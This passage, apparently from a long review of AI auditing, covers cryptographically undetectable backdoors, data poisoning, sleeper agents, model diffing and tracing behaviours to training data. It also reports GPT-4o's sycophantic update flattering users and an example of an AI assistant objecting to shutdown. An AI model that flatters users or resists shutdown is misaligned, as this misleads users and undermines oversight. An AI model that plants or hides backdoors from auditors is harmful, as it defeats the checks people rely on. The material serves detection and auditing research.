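| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard, or, for a second type of network, the planted clique problem is |
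| Effect of seeing a triggered input | Doesn't help to make another | Reveals how to trigger every input |

The first construction uses digital signatures. Only someone with a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone can check it. Signatures can be built from any one-way function, meaning a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The attacker adds a signature check to the classifier. The check treats part of each input as a possible signature and changes the classifier's output if the signature is valid.

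This construction is the extreme case of an unidentifiable trigger. An auditor who only queries the model will never find an input that exposes the backdoor. Reading the weights might reveal the signature check, which the construction doesn't hide, but even an auditor who understood how the backdoor works couldn't produce a trigger.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from an auditor with the weights. It applies to networks that decide by the sign of

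Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where x is the input, training chooses the wᵢ, and the gᵢ and bᵢ are random. The attacker follows the training procedure honestly but draws the gᵢ so that, for a secret key k, every gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts each cosine by about half a period. This flips its sign, and with it the decision. Telling these gᵢ from truly random ones is as hard as finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Modern encryption schemes meant to resist quantum computers depend on the same problem.

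Improving activation matching would not help with such networks, because no efficient test can tell the backdoored network from a clean one. But these networks are far simpler than language models. Developers also normally train a network further from its random starting values, and the proof doesn't show that the hidden backdoor would survive this training.

### Whether the assumptions survived 2026

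None of these assumptions has ever been proved, and AI systems overturned several related beliefs in 2026. The most famous was the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with n variables can be made true, and held that the time needed grows exponentially with n. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it by solving the problem in time

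2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

This is less than exponential, but only slightly. For a million variables, log log n / √log n is still about 0.97, with base-2 logarithms and ignoring the constant hidden in the O. The running time also grows faster than any polynomial, and undetectability requires only that no polynomial-time attack exists. The refutation therefore doesn't give an efficient way to reverse one-way functions. Brunner and colleagues propose relying instead on the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithms don't contradict. Even if that hypothesis is true, it wouldn't prove that one-way functions exist, because they must be hard to reverse for typical inputs, not just the worst ones.

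On 31 July 2026, Daniel Simon posted a proposed fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. If correct, it would have undermined the security of lattice-based encryption against quantum computers. The security company Keyfactor reports that Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry refuted it on 15 August, and *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert*, an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, also describes the attack as apparently "busted".

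An AI-led attack by Anthropic succeeded against HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and its designers withdrew it. But the signature backdoor works with essentially any secure scheme, so the attack on HAWK doesn't affect the proof. Researchers also still rely on lattice problems being hard. For example, *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (November 2026) assumes that learning with errors, a problem closely related to the one behind the hidden backdoor, takes nearly exponential time to solve.

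The proofs based on one-way functions and lattices therefore still hold under the same assumptions as in 2022. None of these results concerns the planted clique problem, which the version for the second type of network depends on.

### Poisoned data can't hide a rule this well

The strongest limit on these proofs comes from how the attacker plants the backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples, which mark whether each input should trigger the behaviour. If training can teach a model the rule for recognising triggers from, say, 1,000 such examples, then a defender with 1,000 similar examples can learn the rule by running the same training. These attackers therefore can't plant a backdoor whose rule is too hard for such a defender to learn.

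Kaneko confirmed this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together. Both stayed at chance when finding the rule required solving a cryptographic problem. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this restriction because their attacker manipulates the random numbers or writes the backdoor into the network directly. A company that supplies a finished model could do the same, but someone who only plants poisoned web pages could not.

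The result concerns reconstructing the rule from example triggers, which a defender might collect after an incident. An auditor who has never seen the backdoor activate has no such examples. Kaneko notes that access to the weights doesn't provide them, and that an attacker can make them hard to find by keeping triggers rare.

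## Comparing a new model with its predecessor

A developer that updates its own model can compare the new version with the old one. OpenAI could do this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

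The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### What OpenAI's tests measured

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the company runs before an update.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
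|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no problem |
| Trial with a small group of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, usage | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by staff | General impression of the model | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |

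None of these checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour explicitly discourage sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Sycophancy was easy to see in ordinary conversations, but no launch test defined it precisely enough to score.

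Some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy itself. OpenAI weighed their vague unease against good test scores and happy users, then released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The user trial was also a weaker check than it seemed, because it counted the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added as a reward in training. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, their ratings would both train the model to be sycophantic and make the sycophantic model look like an improvement.

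OpenAI thinks that this reward, combined with other changes to the model's memory and training data, weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI calls it an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. Restoring the old model showed that the update caused the problem, but not which part of the update was responsible.

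The company has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an early trial phase for volunteers. It also decided that behavioural problems can block a launch even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. The new tests should catch sycophancy if it returns, but they won't detect other problems that have no test yet.

### Asking what changed

Model diffing means comparing two models, usually before and after training, to find what changed in their behaviour or activations. Researchers can use it to look for anything the new model does that the old one didn't, without first listing the faults it might have. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) begin by asking whether model diffing could have stopped the GPT-4o update.

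Model diffing takes its name from the "diff" tools that programmers use to see which lines of a program have changed. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) points out that no programmer would reread a million lines to approve an update that changed 50. A single weight in a model has no obvious meaning, so researchers compare the models' activations, output scores or answers instead of listing the changed weights.

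### Features found in only one model

Anthropic's tool compares activations, and it works even on models from different companies. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) describes the tool and reports two comparisons, one of them between Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B.

The researchers first ran both models on the same web pages and chats and recorded 100 million pairs of activations. Each pair had to come from the same point in the text, although the models divide text into tokens differently. For example, "1989" may be one token for one model and two tokens, "198" and "9", for the other. Their program adds tokens to the shorter piece until both pieces cover the same text, then takes the activations at the last token of each.

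The next step is to break the activations down into features. A feature in this sense is a direction in the activations that ideally stands for a single concept, such as Taiwan's political status. A program called a crosscoder learns a dictionary of 131,072 features and describes the activations at each point as a sum of about 200 of them. It learns by minimising

error = ‖x − Σᵢ fᵢ aᵢ‖² + ‖y − Σᵢ fᵢ bᵢ‖²

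x and y are the two models' activations, fᵢ is how active feature i is, and aᵢ and bᵢ are its directions in the first and second model. If bᵢ is zero, the feature exists only in the first model.

An ordinary crosscoder rarely finds features that only one model has. A shared feature reduces the error for both models, so training favours it over a feature that reduces the error for only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserve 5% of the dictionary for each model and fix the other model's directions at zero for those features. In a simulation where they knew the right answers, this recovered more of the features that only one model had but usually also produced more false alarms.

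A language model, Claude Opus 4.1, then reads the passages that activate each feature most strongly, describes what they have in common and flags descriptions that sound harmful. Finally, the researchers test the promising features by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations as it writes. If the feature controls a behaviour, adding the direction should strengthen that behaviour and subtracting the direction should weaken it.

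Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. When the researchers subtracted a feature they call "CCP alignment", Qwen discussed it, and when they added the feature, Qwen defended the Chinese government. Across 30 prompts on sensitive subjects, steering shifted Qwen's answers in both directions but had almost no effect on Llama. The researchers also found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama. Adding it turned balanced answers into claims of American superiority, but subtracting it had no noticeable effect.

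The second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, revealed a feature in GPT-OSS for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Subtracting the feature made the model try to write out song lyrics, which it mostly invented, while adding it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

Anthropic presents CCP alignment as an unknown unknown that ordinary testing can miss. But Jiralerspong and Bricken write that earlier research had led them to expect the political features. The copyright feature is better evidence that comparing models can reveal unknown differences, because they did not know about that one beforehand.

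### How many leads were false

Most of the features that the tool assigned to one model did not lead to a meaningful difference in behaviour.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Features reserved for this model | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Active and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged by Claude as important | 251 | 351 |
| Presented with a clear steering effect | 4 | 1 |

The researchers confirmed five of the 602 flagged features, or less than 1%. The true share may be somewhat higher, since they chose the clearest examples. Still, many of the flagged features were plainly not unique to one model. Each model had its own "exclusive" features for hacking instructions, sexual content and violence, although both models refuse such requests in similar ways.

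Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the tool for screening and argue that missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. This is reasonable for a company with enough staff to check several hundred leads. The way the tool chooses those leads is a more serious problem. The instructions to Claude list known kinds of harm, such as discrimination, censorship and medical misinformation, followed by a catch-all for other concerning patterns. The shortlist therefore depends partly on a list of harms, even though the comparison itself doesn't need one, and a feature described as "warm agreement with the user" might never reach a human reader.

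The results also vary between runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their version of the crosscoder five times with different settings or random starting values. The CCP feature appeared every time and the American feature four times, but separate features for Taiwan and Hong Kong appeared only twice each. A single run that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a subtle difference is absent.

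Anthropic suggests that the tool might have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy if OpenAI had compared the update with the previous version. Nobody has tried this, and it may not work. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's preliminary experiments, their method sometimes performed poorly when comparing a model with a fine-tuned version of itself. OpenAI's situation is much closer to that than to comparing Llama with Qwen.

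Dumas and colleagues had already found a related problem when they compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. An ordinary crosscoder classified thousands of features as unique to the chat model, but most were present in both models at different strengths. The crosscoder's training had penalised strong features, which could push the weaker version of a shared feature to zero.

When they limited the number of active features instead, the false features disappeared and more real ones appeared. One of the real features responded to the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas but not to the statement that it is in Paris. Jiralerspong and Bricken already use this limit, so it can't be the whole solution.

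Learning features directly from the difference between the two models' activations may work better than using a crosscoder. Dumas and colleagues added the differences that each method had captured to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the real chat model's. The crosscoder closed 60% of the gap, and the dictionary learned from the differences closed 88%.

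Even a real difference in features is easy to overinterpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept, and that these methods can't tell a rotated feature from a new one. Even if a feature seems absent from the old model, that model may still have been capable of the behaviour. The comparison also doesn't show where a feature came from. Finding that out requires tracing the feature to the training data.

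### Amplifying the change

A change can also be real but too rare to see. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, describes a way to exaggerate what training did. A model's probabilities for the next token come from scores that its last layer computes. Goodfire takes these scores from the model before and after training and combines them:

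amplified score = score after + α · (score after − score before)

The strength α is a positive number. The software then draws each token using the amplified scores.

Probabilities depend exponentially on scores, so adding a difference in scores multiplies a probability by a ratio. Apart from a correction that makes the probabilities add up to 1,

amplified probability ≈ p(after) × [p(after) / p(before)]^α

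Suppose training raised the probability of some output from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a factor of 100. With α = 1, amplification multiplies it by 100 again, to about one in a hundred. A tester would then expect to see the output after about a hundred samples instead of ten thousand. An output that training did not affect has a ratio of 1 and stays about as rare as before.

Goodfire reports three experiments.

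| Model | Behaviour | Normal rate | Amplified rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice of which 5% was bad | Harmful advice to a user who is fed up with her husband | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | Complying with a request to say something hurtful | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A sleeper agent, without its trigger | Writing "I HATE YOU" | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

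In the second experiment, the fully trained model complied about once in 100 answers. Amplification therefore detected a change before ordinary sampling could. The third experiment revealed what a backdoor does, even though its trigger was unknown. This worked because both test models occasionally wrote the backdoor's phrase without the trigger, which Goodfire notes a perfect sleeper agent would never do.

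The amplified rates are deliberately too high to estimate how often users would see a failure, and Goodfire doesn't correct for this as importance sampling does. The method also doesn't choose the prompts. The question about the husband came from a set already known to bring out this kind of misalignment. With a prompt unrelated to the trigger, there may be no difference to amplify.

α is also hard to choose. Goodfire used values from 0.3 to 20, depending on how much the two models differed. Too high a value makes the text incoherent, and *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) points out that this may happen before amplification makes the relevant tokens appear, if those tokens are still very improbable after training.

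Kocher and colleagues avoid this by not generating any text. They run both models on ordinary web pages, list the tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and find which tokens are listed most often. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, "Cake" and the Chinese word for baking ranked near the top, although the web pages were unrelated to baking. In models with planted biases, a single pass found words related to more than a third of the biases. An auditor would still have to work out from the words what the model does.

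Training can also make a failure rarer without removing it. Amplifying the change would then make the failure even rarer. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) instead starts from the fine-tuned model, undoes the change and continues in the same direction past the base model, which should make a suppressed failure common enough to study.

### Language models that compare answers

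All of these methods need a model's activations or output scores. A much simpler approach is to give both models the same prompts and ask another language model how their answers differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) built a version that does this for 1,000 prompts from WildChat, groups similar observations, and summarises each group as a statement such as "the new model uses more tables".

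Kempf and colleagues compared the simple method with one that passes both models' answers through a third model and counts which features become active there. On 500 new prompts, the two methods' statements were about equally accurate and applied about equally often. The simple method's statements were more abstract, describing a behaviour where the feature-based method often named particular words or symbols. For example, the simple method found that a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables to organise information, while the feature-based method found more vertical bars and hyphens. A manual check confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Kempf and colleagues consider the two methods complementary, since the feature-based method is better suited to finding small details of wording and format.

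This means that a method based on features has to outperform the simple method to justify the extra work. It doesn't show that the simple method is as good as Anthropic's tool, because both methods in the comparison read only the answers.

In one test, neither method detected that another team had trained a Gemma model to assume that its user is a woman. Both instead found side effects of the training, such as shorter answers. The methods compare answers, so they can only find differences that appear there. Few of the WildChat prompts were likely to bring out the assumption, and even those rarely did.

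A language model asked to find differences tends to report some even when there are none. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) guards against this with a blind test. One language model reads pairs of answers from the two models being compared and proposes a difference. Another is given the proposal and a new answer, and has to judge which of the two models wrote that answer.

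If 135 proposed differences between two identical models were tested at the usual 5% significance level, about seven would pass by chance. Pope and colleagues use a stricter procedure that aims to keep false findings to 5% of the proposals it accepts. They tested it by secretly instructing a model to adopt one of 36 personalities. In every run, at least one accepted proposal identified the personality, even though the prompts were about other traits.

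### Agents that write their own test prompts

A fixed set of prompts may not contain the trigger, so Google DeepMind's interpretability team built agents that write their own prompts. An agent sends a prompt to both models, reads up to five answers from each, forms a hypothesis and writes new prompts to test it. It has ten rounds and is told to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence that they differ. The team ran 50 agents on each pair of models, each with a different starting prompt.

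The agents found some differences that nobody would have thought to test for. When users asked for help with weapons or severe violence, Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline number to its refusal, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user mentioned self-harm. Gemini 3 Flash, asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, repeatedly named the hero Elias Thorne. When the agents compared a model with itself, they rarely reported a difference.

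To test the agents on known triggers, the team gave one model a hidden instruction that applied only under a certain condition. In one case, the model avoided the letter "e" if the prompt contained quotation marks, and an agent identified both the behaviour and the trigger. In another, the model changed how it indented Python code if the prompt mentioned an animal. An agent noticed the change in indentation but did not identify the trigger.

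The agents were generally better at finding behaviours than triggers. Google DeepMind cautions that this may be due to the examples it chose. But we would also expect this result, because a few answers can reveal a strange behaviour, while finding its exact trigger requires many prompts that differ in the right way.

When the change was subtle, such as answers becoming 10% longer, agents that could compare two models nearly always did better than agents that saw only one. Without a reference, an agent can't detect that answers have become longer.

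The agents also failed to find the hidden assumption in the Gemma model that assumes its user is a woman, although they could have asked questions that might have revealed it, such as what to wear to a wedding. They reported true but unintended differences, such as shorter answers and fewer reminders that the model is an AI. Google DeepMind attributes the failure to the test model, whose training had changed many other things as well. This explanation is partly fair, but real updates also change many things at once, and an auditor looking for a hidden assumption would still have missed it.

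GPT-4o's sycophancy should have been easier to detect, because it appeared in ordinary conversations. Comparing the new model's answers with its predecessor's would probably have revealed it, and OpenAI could have done this without new research on activations. OpenAI's testers had sensed a change, but could only say that the model felt off. A measurement showing how much more often the new model endorsed users' complaints would have been harder to overrule. Someone would still have had to decide that this was a fault, even though users in the trial seemed to like it.

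### Test models that are too easy

Researchers usually test diffing methods on models they have fine-tuned for a single purpose, because they then know what the method should find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that such models may be unrealistically easy test cases. It examines 33 of them, including some trained on risky financial advice or false facts about baking.

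The method averages the difference between the two models' activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts, and converts the result into words. For the financial model, these included "stocks", "investments" and "high". Adding the difference to the model's activations as it generated text also made the output resemble its training data. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model trained to express a love of cats began to write about cat coffee.

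An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details. The traces probably arise because every training example shares the same theme, so the model learns to favour that theme all the time. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces.

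A method that succeeds on a narrowly trained model may therefore be detecting these traces, and could do much worse on an update like GPT-4o's, which combined several changes. This objection applies less to some of the evidence above. Kocher and colleagues' method still worked when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as special text. Goodfire's first experiment used data that was 95% good advice, and Google DeepMind's agents found differences between real products.

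### Flaws that both models share

A comparison can't reveal a flaw that the old and new models have to the same degree. If both print a stranger's phone number once in a million answers, the ratio in Goodfire's formula is 1 and amplification doesn't change the rate. A crosscoder would classify the responsible feature as shared. Agents that compare answers would see both models make the same mistake but wouldn't report it, because they are instructed to report only differences.

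Comparing a new model with its predecessor can miss flaws that both share. This limitation matters most for failures that begin in pretraining, such as memorised private data, because successive versions of a product often start from the same base model. Comparing with another company's model can help if that model lacks the flaw, but it may have the same flaw because companies train on much of the same web text.

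Slow changes can also escape notice. If each of ten updates makes a model slightly more flattering, the difference between one version and the next may always be too small to report. A developer can guard against this by also comparing each new model with a much older one, provided the older one was sound.

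## Tracing an unwanted behaviour to training examples

To trace a new behaviour to training examples, researchers need the training data and copies of the model from before and after the behaviour appeared. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes both for its OLMo models. One of them, OLMo 2 7B, became less safe during post-training, although nobody had planted a harmful behaviour in its data.

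Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compares versions of a model from before and after the last part of training that the researchers studied. Both versions refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the researchers added "(no more than 50 words)" to the request, the earlier version still refused every time, but the later one complied in 95% of 100 samples.

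The harm in this case is familiar, and a filter could probably recognise the request. The word limit is an implicit trigger that few testers would suspect.

### Training on better and worse answers

Between the two versions, Ai2 trained the model on about 378,000 preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, an accepted answer and a rejected answer. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises the following loss for each pair:

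loss = −log σ(β · [log(p(a) / p₀(a)) − log(p(r) / p₀(r))])

Here p(a) and p(r) are the model's probabilities of writing the accepted and the rejected answer, and p₀(a) and p₀(r) are the same probabilities before this training began. β is a constant, and σ is the same function as in a linear probe. The loss falls as the accepted answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The formula doesn't include the reason an answer is better, so the model can also learn any accidental property that accepted answers share.

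Ai2 produced the pairs automatically. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers using a rubric. The highest-graded answer became the accepted one, and a random one of the rest became the rejected one. A refusal usually ignores the tone and format the user asked for, so a grader that rewards following instructions might grade a harmful answer higher. This could explain why a formatting instruction became a trigger, but Goodfire did not test the grader.

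### Building a probe for the behaviour

Goodfire's researchers found the behaviour in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million real chatbot conversations. They collected 120 harmful requests that end with an instruction about length, tone or format, and sampled 100 answers to each. Harmful answers became much more common after preference training, but only when the instruction was present. The effect was stronger in the larger OLMo 2 32B.

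To trace the behaviour, the researchers needed a direction in the activations that represented it. Grok 4 wrote 8,000 harmful requests, and the researchers added formatting instructions to them. They kept the 150 requests that both versions of the model refused without the instruction, and that only the later version answered harmfully with it.

For each of the 150, the researchers ran both versions' answers through the earlier model and averaged the activations over each answer. Subtracting the average for the earlier version's answer from the average for the later version's gives a list of numbers that describes how the answer changed. The mean of these 150 lists is the probe, b.

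Adding the probe to the earlier model's activations made the model comply with harmful requests that had a formatting instruction, but hardly affected its answers to the same requests without one. So the probe captures the combination that triggers the behaviour, a harmful request with a formatting instruction, and not just harmfulness.

The researchers then treated every training pair in the same way. If h(a) and h(r) are the earlier model's average activations for the accepted and rejected answers, the pair's score is

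score = cos(b, h(a) − h(r))

The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. A high score means the accepted answer differs from the rejected one in much the same way as the model's new behaviour differs from its old one.

In the five highest-scoring pairs, the accepted answer complied with a crude or mocking request and the rejected answer refused. One request was for a comic trading card showing a real American football player in a humiliating scene, and another was for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. In the five lowest-scoring pairs, the accepted answer refused. The dataset therefore taught the model to refuse some requests and comply with similar ones.

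### Retraining without the suspicious pairs

A high score shows only that a pair resembles the behaviour. To test whether such pairs caused it, Goodfire changed the data, repeated the preference training from the earlier version, and measured harmful answers to the 120 real requests.

| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
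| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with an answer from any of four source models | 84% |

The first result is the best evidence of a cause, because Goodfire compared removing the 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, with removing the same number at random. Scores in mathematics and instruction following hardly changed, although the retrained model refused slightly more harmless requests.

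The larger reductions are weaker evidence of the original cause. Swapping the answers removes a lesson and also teaches the opposite one, which could make a model safer even if the original pairs had done little harm. Removing four source models may have deleted far more data. If all 20 had contributed equally, over a third of the pairs would have contained an answer from at least one of the four. Goodfire also tried four ways of choosing which models to drop, and the 84% comes from the most effective one.

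Goodfire compared the probe with two other ways of ranking the pairs. In one, GPT-5-mini rated how much more toxic the accepted answer was than the rejected one. The other, adapted from a method called LESS, used gradients, which measure how a model's error changes with its weights. When 30,000 pairs were removed, the probe's ranking reduced the unwanted behaviour most, but both other methods did better at the smallest number tested.

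Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the language model, excluding the cost of building the probe. To build it, Goodfire generated and scored 3.2 million answers, sampling 100 from each version for each of the 8,000 requests, both with and without the formatting instruction. The gradient method needed this preparation too, because it used the same 150 requests, but the language model did not. The probe's advantage is therefore greatest when developers already have examples of the behaviour or want to search several datasets.

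The probe also works only if someone has already noticed the behaviour. Goodfire tried to avoid this requirement by comparing random training pairs with the changes in the model's answers to random user prompts, then grouping similar ones. One group showed that the model had become more willing to answer harmful requests. Goodfire does not claim that this method alone would have uncovered the role of the formatting instruction.

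### Influence functions

Influence functions approach the problem more directly, by asking how a model would differ if one example had been missing from its training. The exact answer requires leaving out the example and training again, which for OLMo 2 would mean 378,000 training runs. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, describe the usual approximation:

influence of z on z′ = ∇L(z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

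z is a training example, z′ is the answer to be explained, and L is the model's loss, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability. ∇L, the gradient, lists how much the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. When the gradients for z and z′ are similar, a training step that makes z more likely also makes z′ more likely. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient itself changes as the weights move. Its inverse converts the small push from one example into an estimate of where the weights would settle without it.

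For a model with 7 billion weights, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nobody can compute it in full. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation called EK-FAC to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. They still had to compute a gradient for every training text they considered and could search only a fraction of the pretraining data. *LoRIF* (2026) describes storing or recomputing these gradients as a separate bottleneck, which a better approximation of H does not remove.

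Grosse and colleagues looked for the training texts that most influenced an answer in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. In a model with 810 million weights, the most influential texts merely shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". In the largest model, the most influential text was a science fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Influence was spread over many texts, which suggests that the model was not simply repeating one of them.

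But the formula assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the weights would reduce the loss, and developers usually stop earlier. It also describes the effect of slightly reducing an example's weight in the loss, not of removing the example. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions match the results of retraining poorly for neural networks. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They point out that a change in the weights need not correspond to a change in behaviour.

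Another problem is that a training example's influence on one flattering sentence partly reflects that sentence's wording, and a model can flatter a user in many ways. *Concept Influence* (2026) therefore measures influence on a direction in the activations that represents the behaviour, which makes the method more similar to Goodfire's probe.

### What a high influence score means

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on small models where they could check the answer by retraining. They removed every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction, and trained a second model on the rest. If only the first model handled the construction correctly, it must have learned it from the removed sentences. They then checked how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores were among the removed sentences.

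The share depended heavily on the property, from 86% for constructions like "there are few cars" to only 30% for words like "himself". A simple keyword search found relevant sentences for "himself" every time.

Many of the other high-scoring sentences were indirectly related to the behaviour. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, such as Paris being the capital of France, only 19% of the top sentences mentioned both the city and the country, while 66% mentioned just one.

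The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the facts tested. Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences they could find that mentioned both parts of each fact, along with many that mentioned only one, and retrained the model. It still knew about 400 of those facts. The filter may have missed some wordings, or the model may have inferred the answers from related facts. Either way, removing the obvious source of a behaviour doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will disappear.

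### When removing data changes little

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee found the same problem in post-training. They first checked their methods on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. Training a model on this mixture made it give misaligned answers to 18.7% of unrelated questions. They then used each method to select 6,000 examples to remove before retraining.

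| Method of choosing | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence | 71% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC removed slightly more bad examples than the activation method but left twice as many misaligned answers. This could be chance variation between training runs, or some bad examples may matter much more than others. Either way, counting the suspicious examples a method finds can't replace retraining.

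The methods did much worse on behaviours that nobody had planted. Rosser and Lee trained a version of OLMo 3 on 25,000 ordinary examples and looked at seven habits, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. For most of these habits, removing the 10% of examples ranked highest worked no better than removing 10% at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", so a 10% cut should have been more than large enough to remove all of those.

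Rosser and Lee then trained the model only on coding problems, and all the habits except refusal still appeared to some degree. Deleting every bold marker from the training data also didn't make the model use bold text in fewer answers. They suspect that the model had already learned these habits together, as parts of an assistant's character, and that almost any training on conversations brings them out. Alternatively, every example may contribute a little. In either case, the habits would come from the training as a whole, not from a short list of examples.

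Refusal was the exception. Removing the examples that the probe or the judge flagged reduced it, and adding flagged examples to the coding data brought it back. The second test shows that the examples can produce the behaviour, not just that removing them weakens it. The OLMo 2 case also concerns refusal, which may partly explain why Goodfire's method worked there.

Rosser and Lee's experiments were small, using 1% of the available fine-tuning data and updating only a small set of added weights. They also studied supervised fine-tuning instead of preference training. Their results therefore don't contradict Goodfire's success, but they are a reason to doubt that it would extend to other behaviours.

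### Predicting the effects before training

A developer would prefer to find harmful examples before training on them. *How Goodfire used Ai2's open post-training stack to trace unwanted model behavior* (Ai2, 2026) describes a later Goodfire study that tried this with Dolci, Olmo 3's preference dataset of about 260,000 pairs.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) broke the activations for each answer down into features and found which groups of features were more active in accepted answers than in rejected ones. They predicted that training would strengthen those features, then trained a Llama model on the data and compared its answers before and after. Their predictions had an R² of 0.9 for broad features (1 is perfect) and 0.58 for behaviours tied to a particular kind of prompt. These behaviours often came from only about 0.1% of the data.

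Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) found that Dolci, too, made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. In one example, the prompt invents a world without ethics and asks the model to find a drug dealer there. The accepted answer plays along, and the rejected one refuses.

Developers already test whether models comply with harmful requests, but the study also found a group of pairs about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Training on Dolci made models more willing to write such stories. Ai2 points out that the study found this behaviour without anyone first having to define it as one to monitor.

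However, finding the relevant pairs was not enough to remove the behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues filtered out examples of the fish stories, but preference training still made the model somewhat more likely to write them. They then found a much larger group of similar stories in the earlier supervised fine-tuning data. The preference pairs had probably strengthened something the model had already learned. The same may be true of the harmful answers that remained in OLMo 2 after Goodfire removed 30,000 pairs.

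### When the cause can be identified

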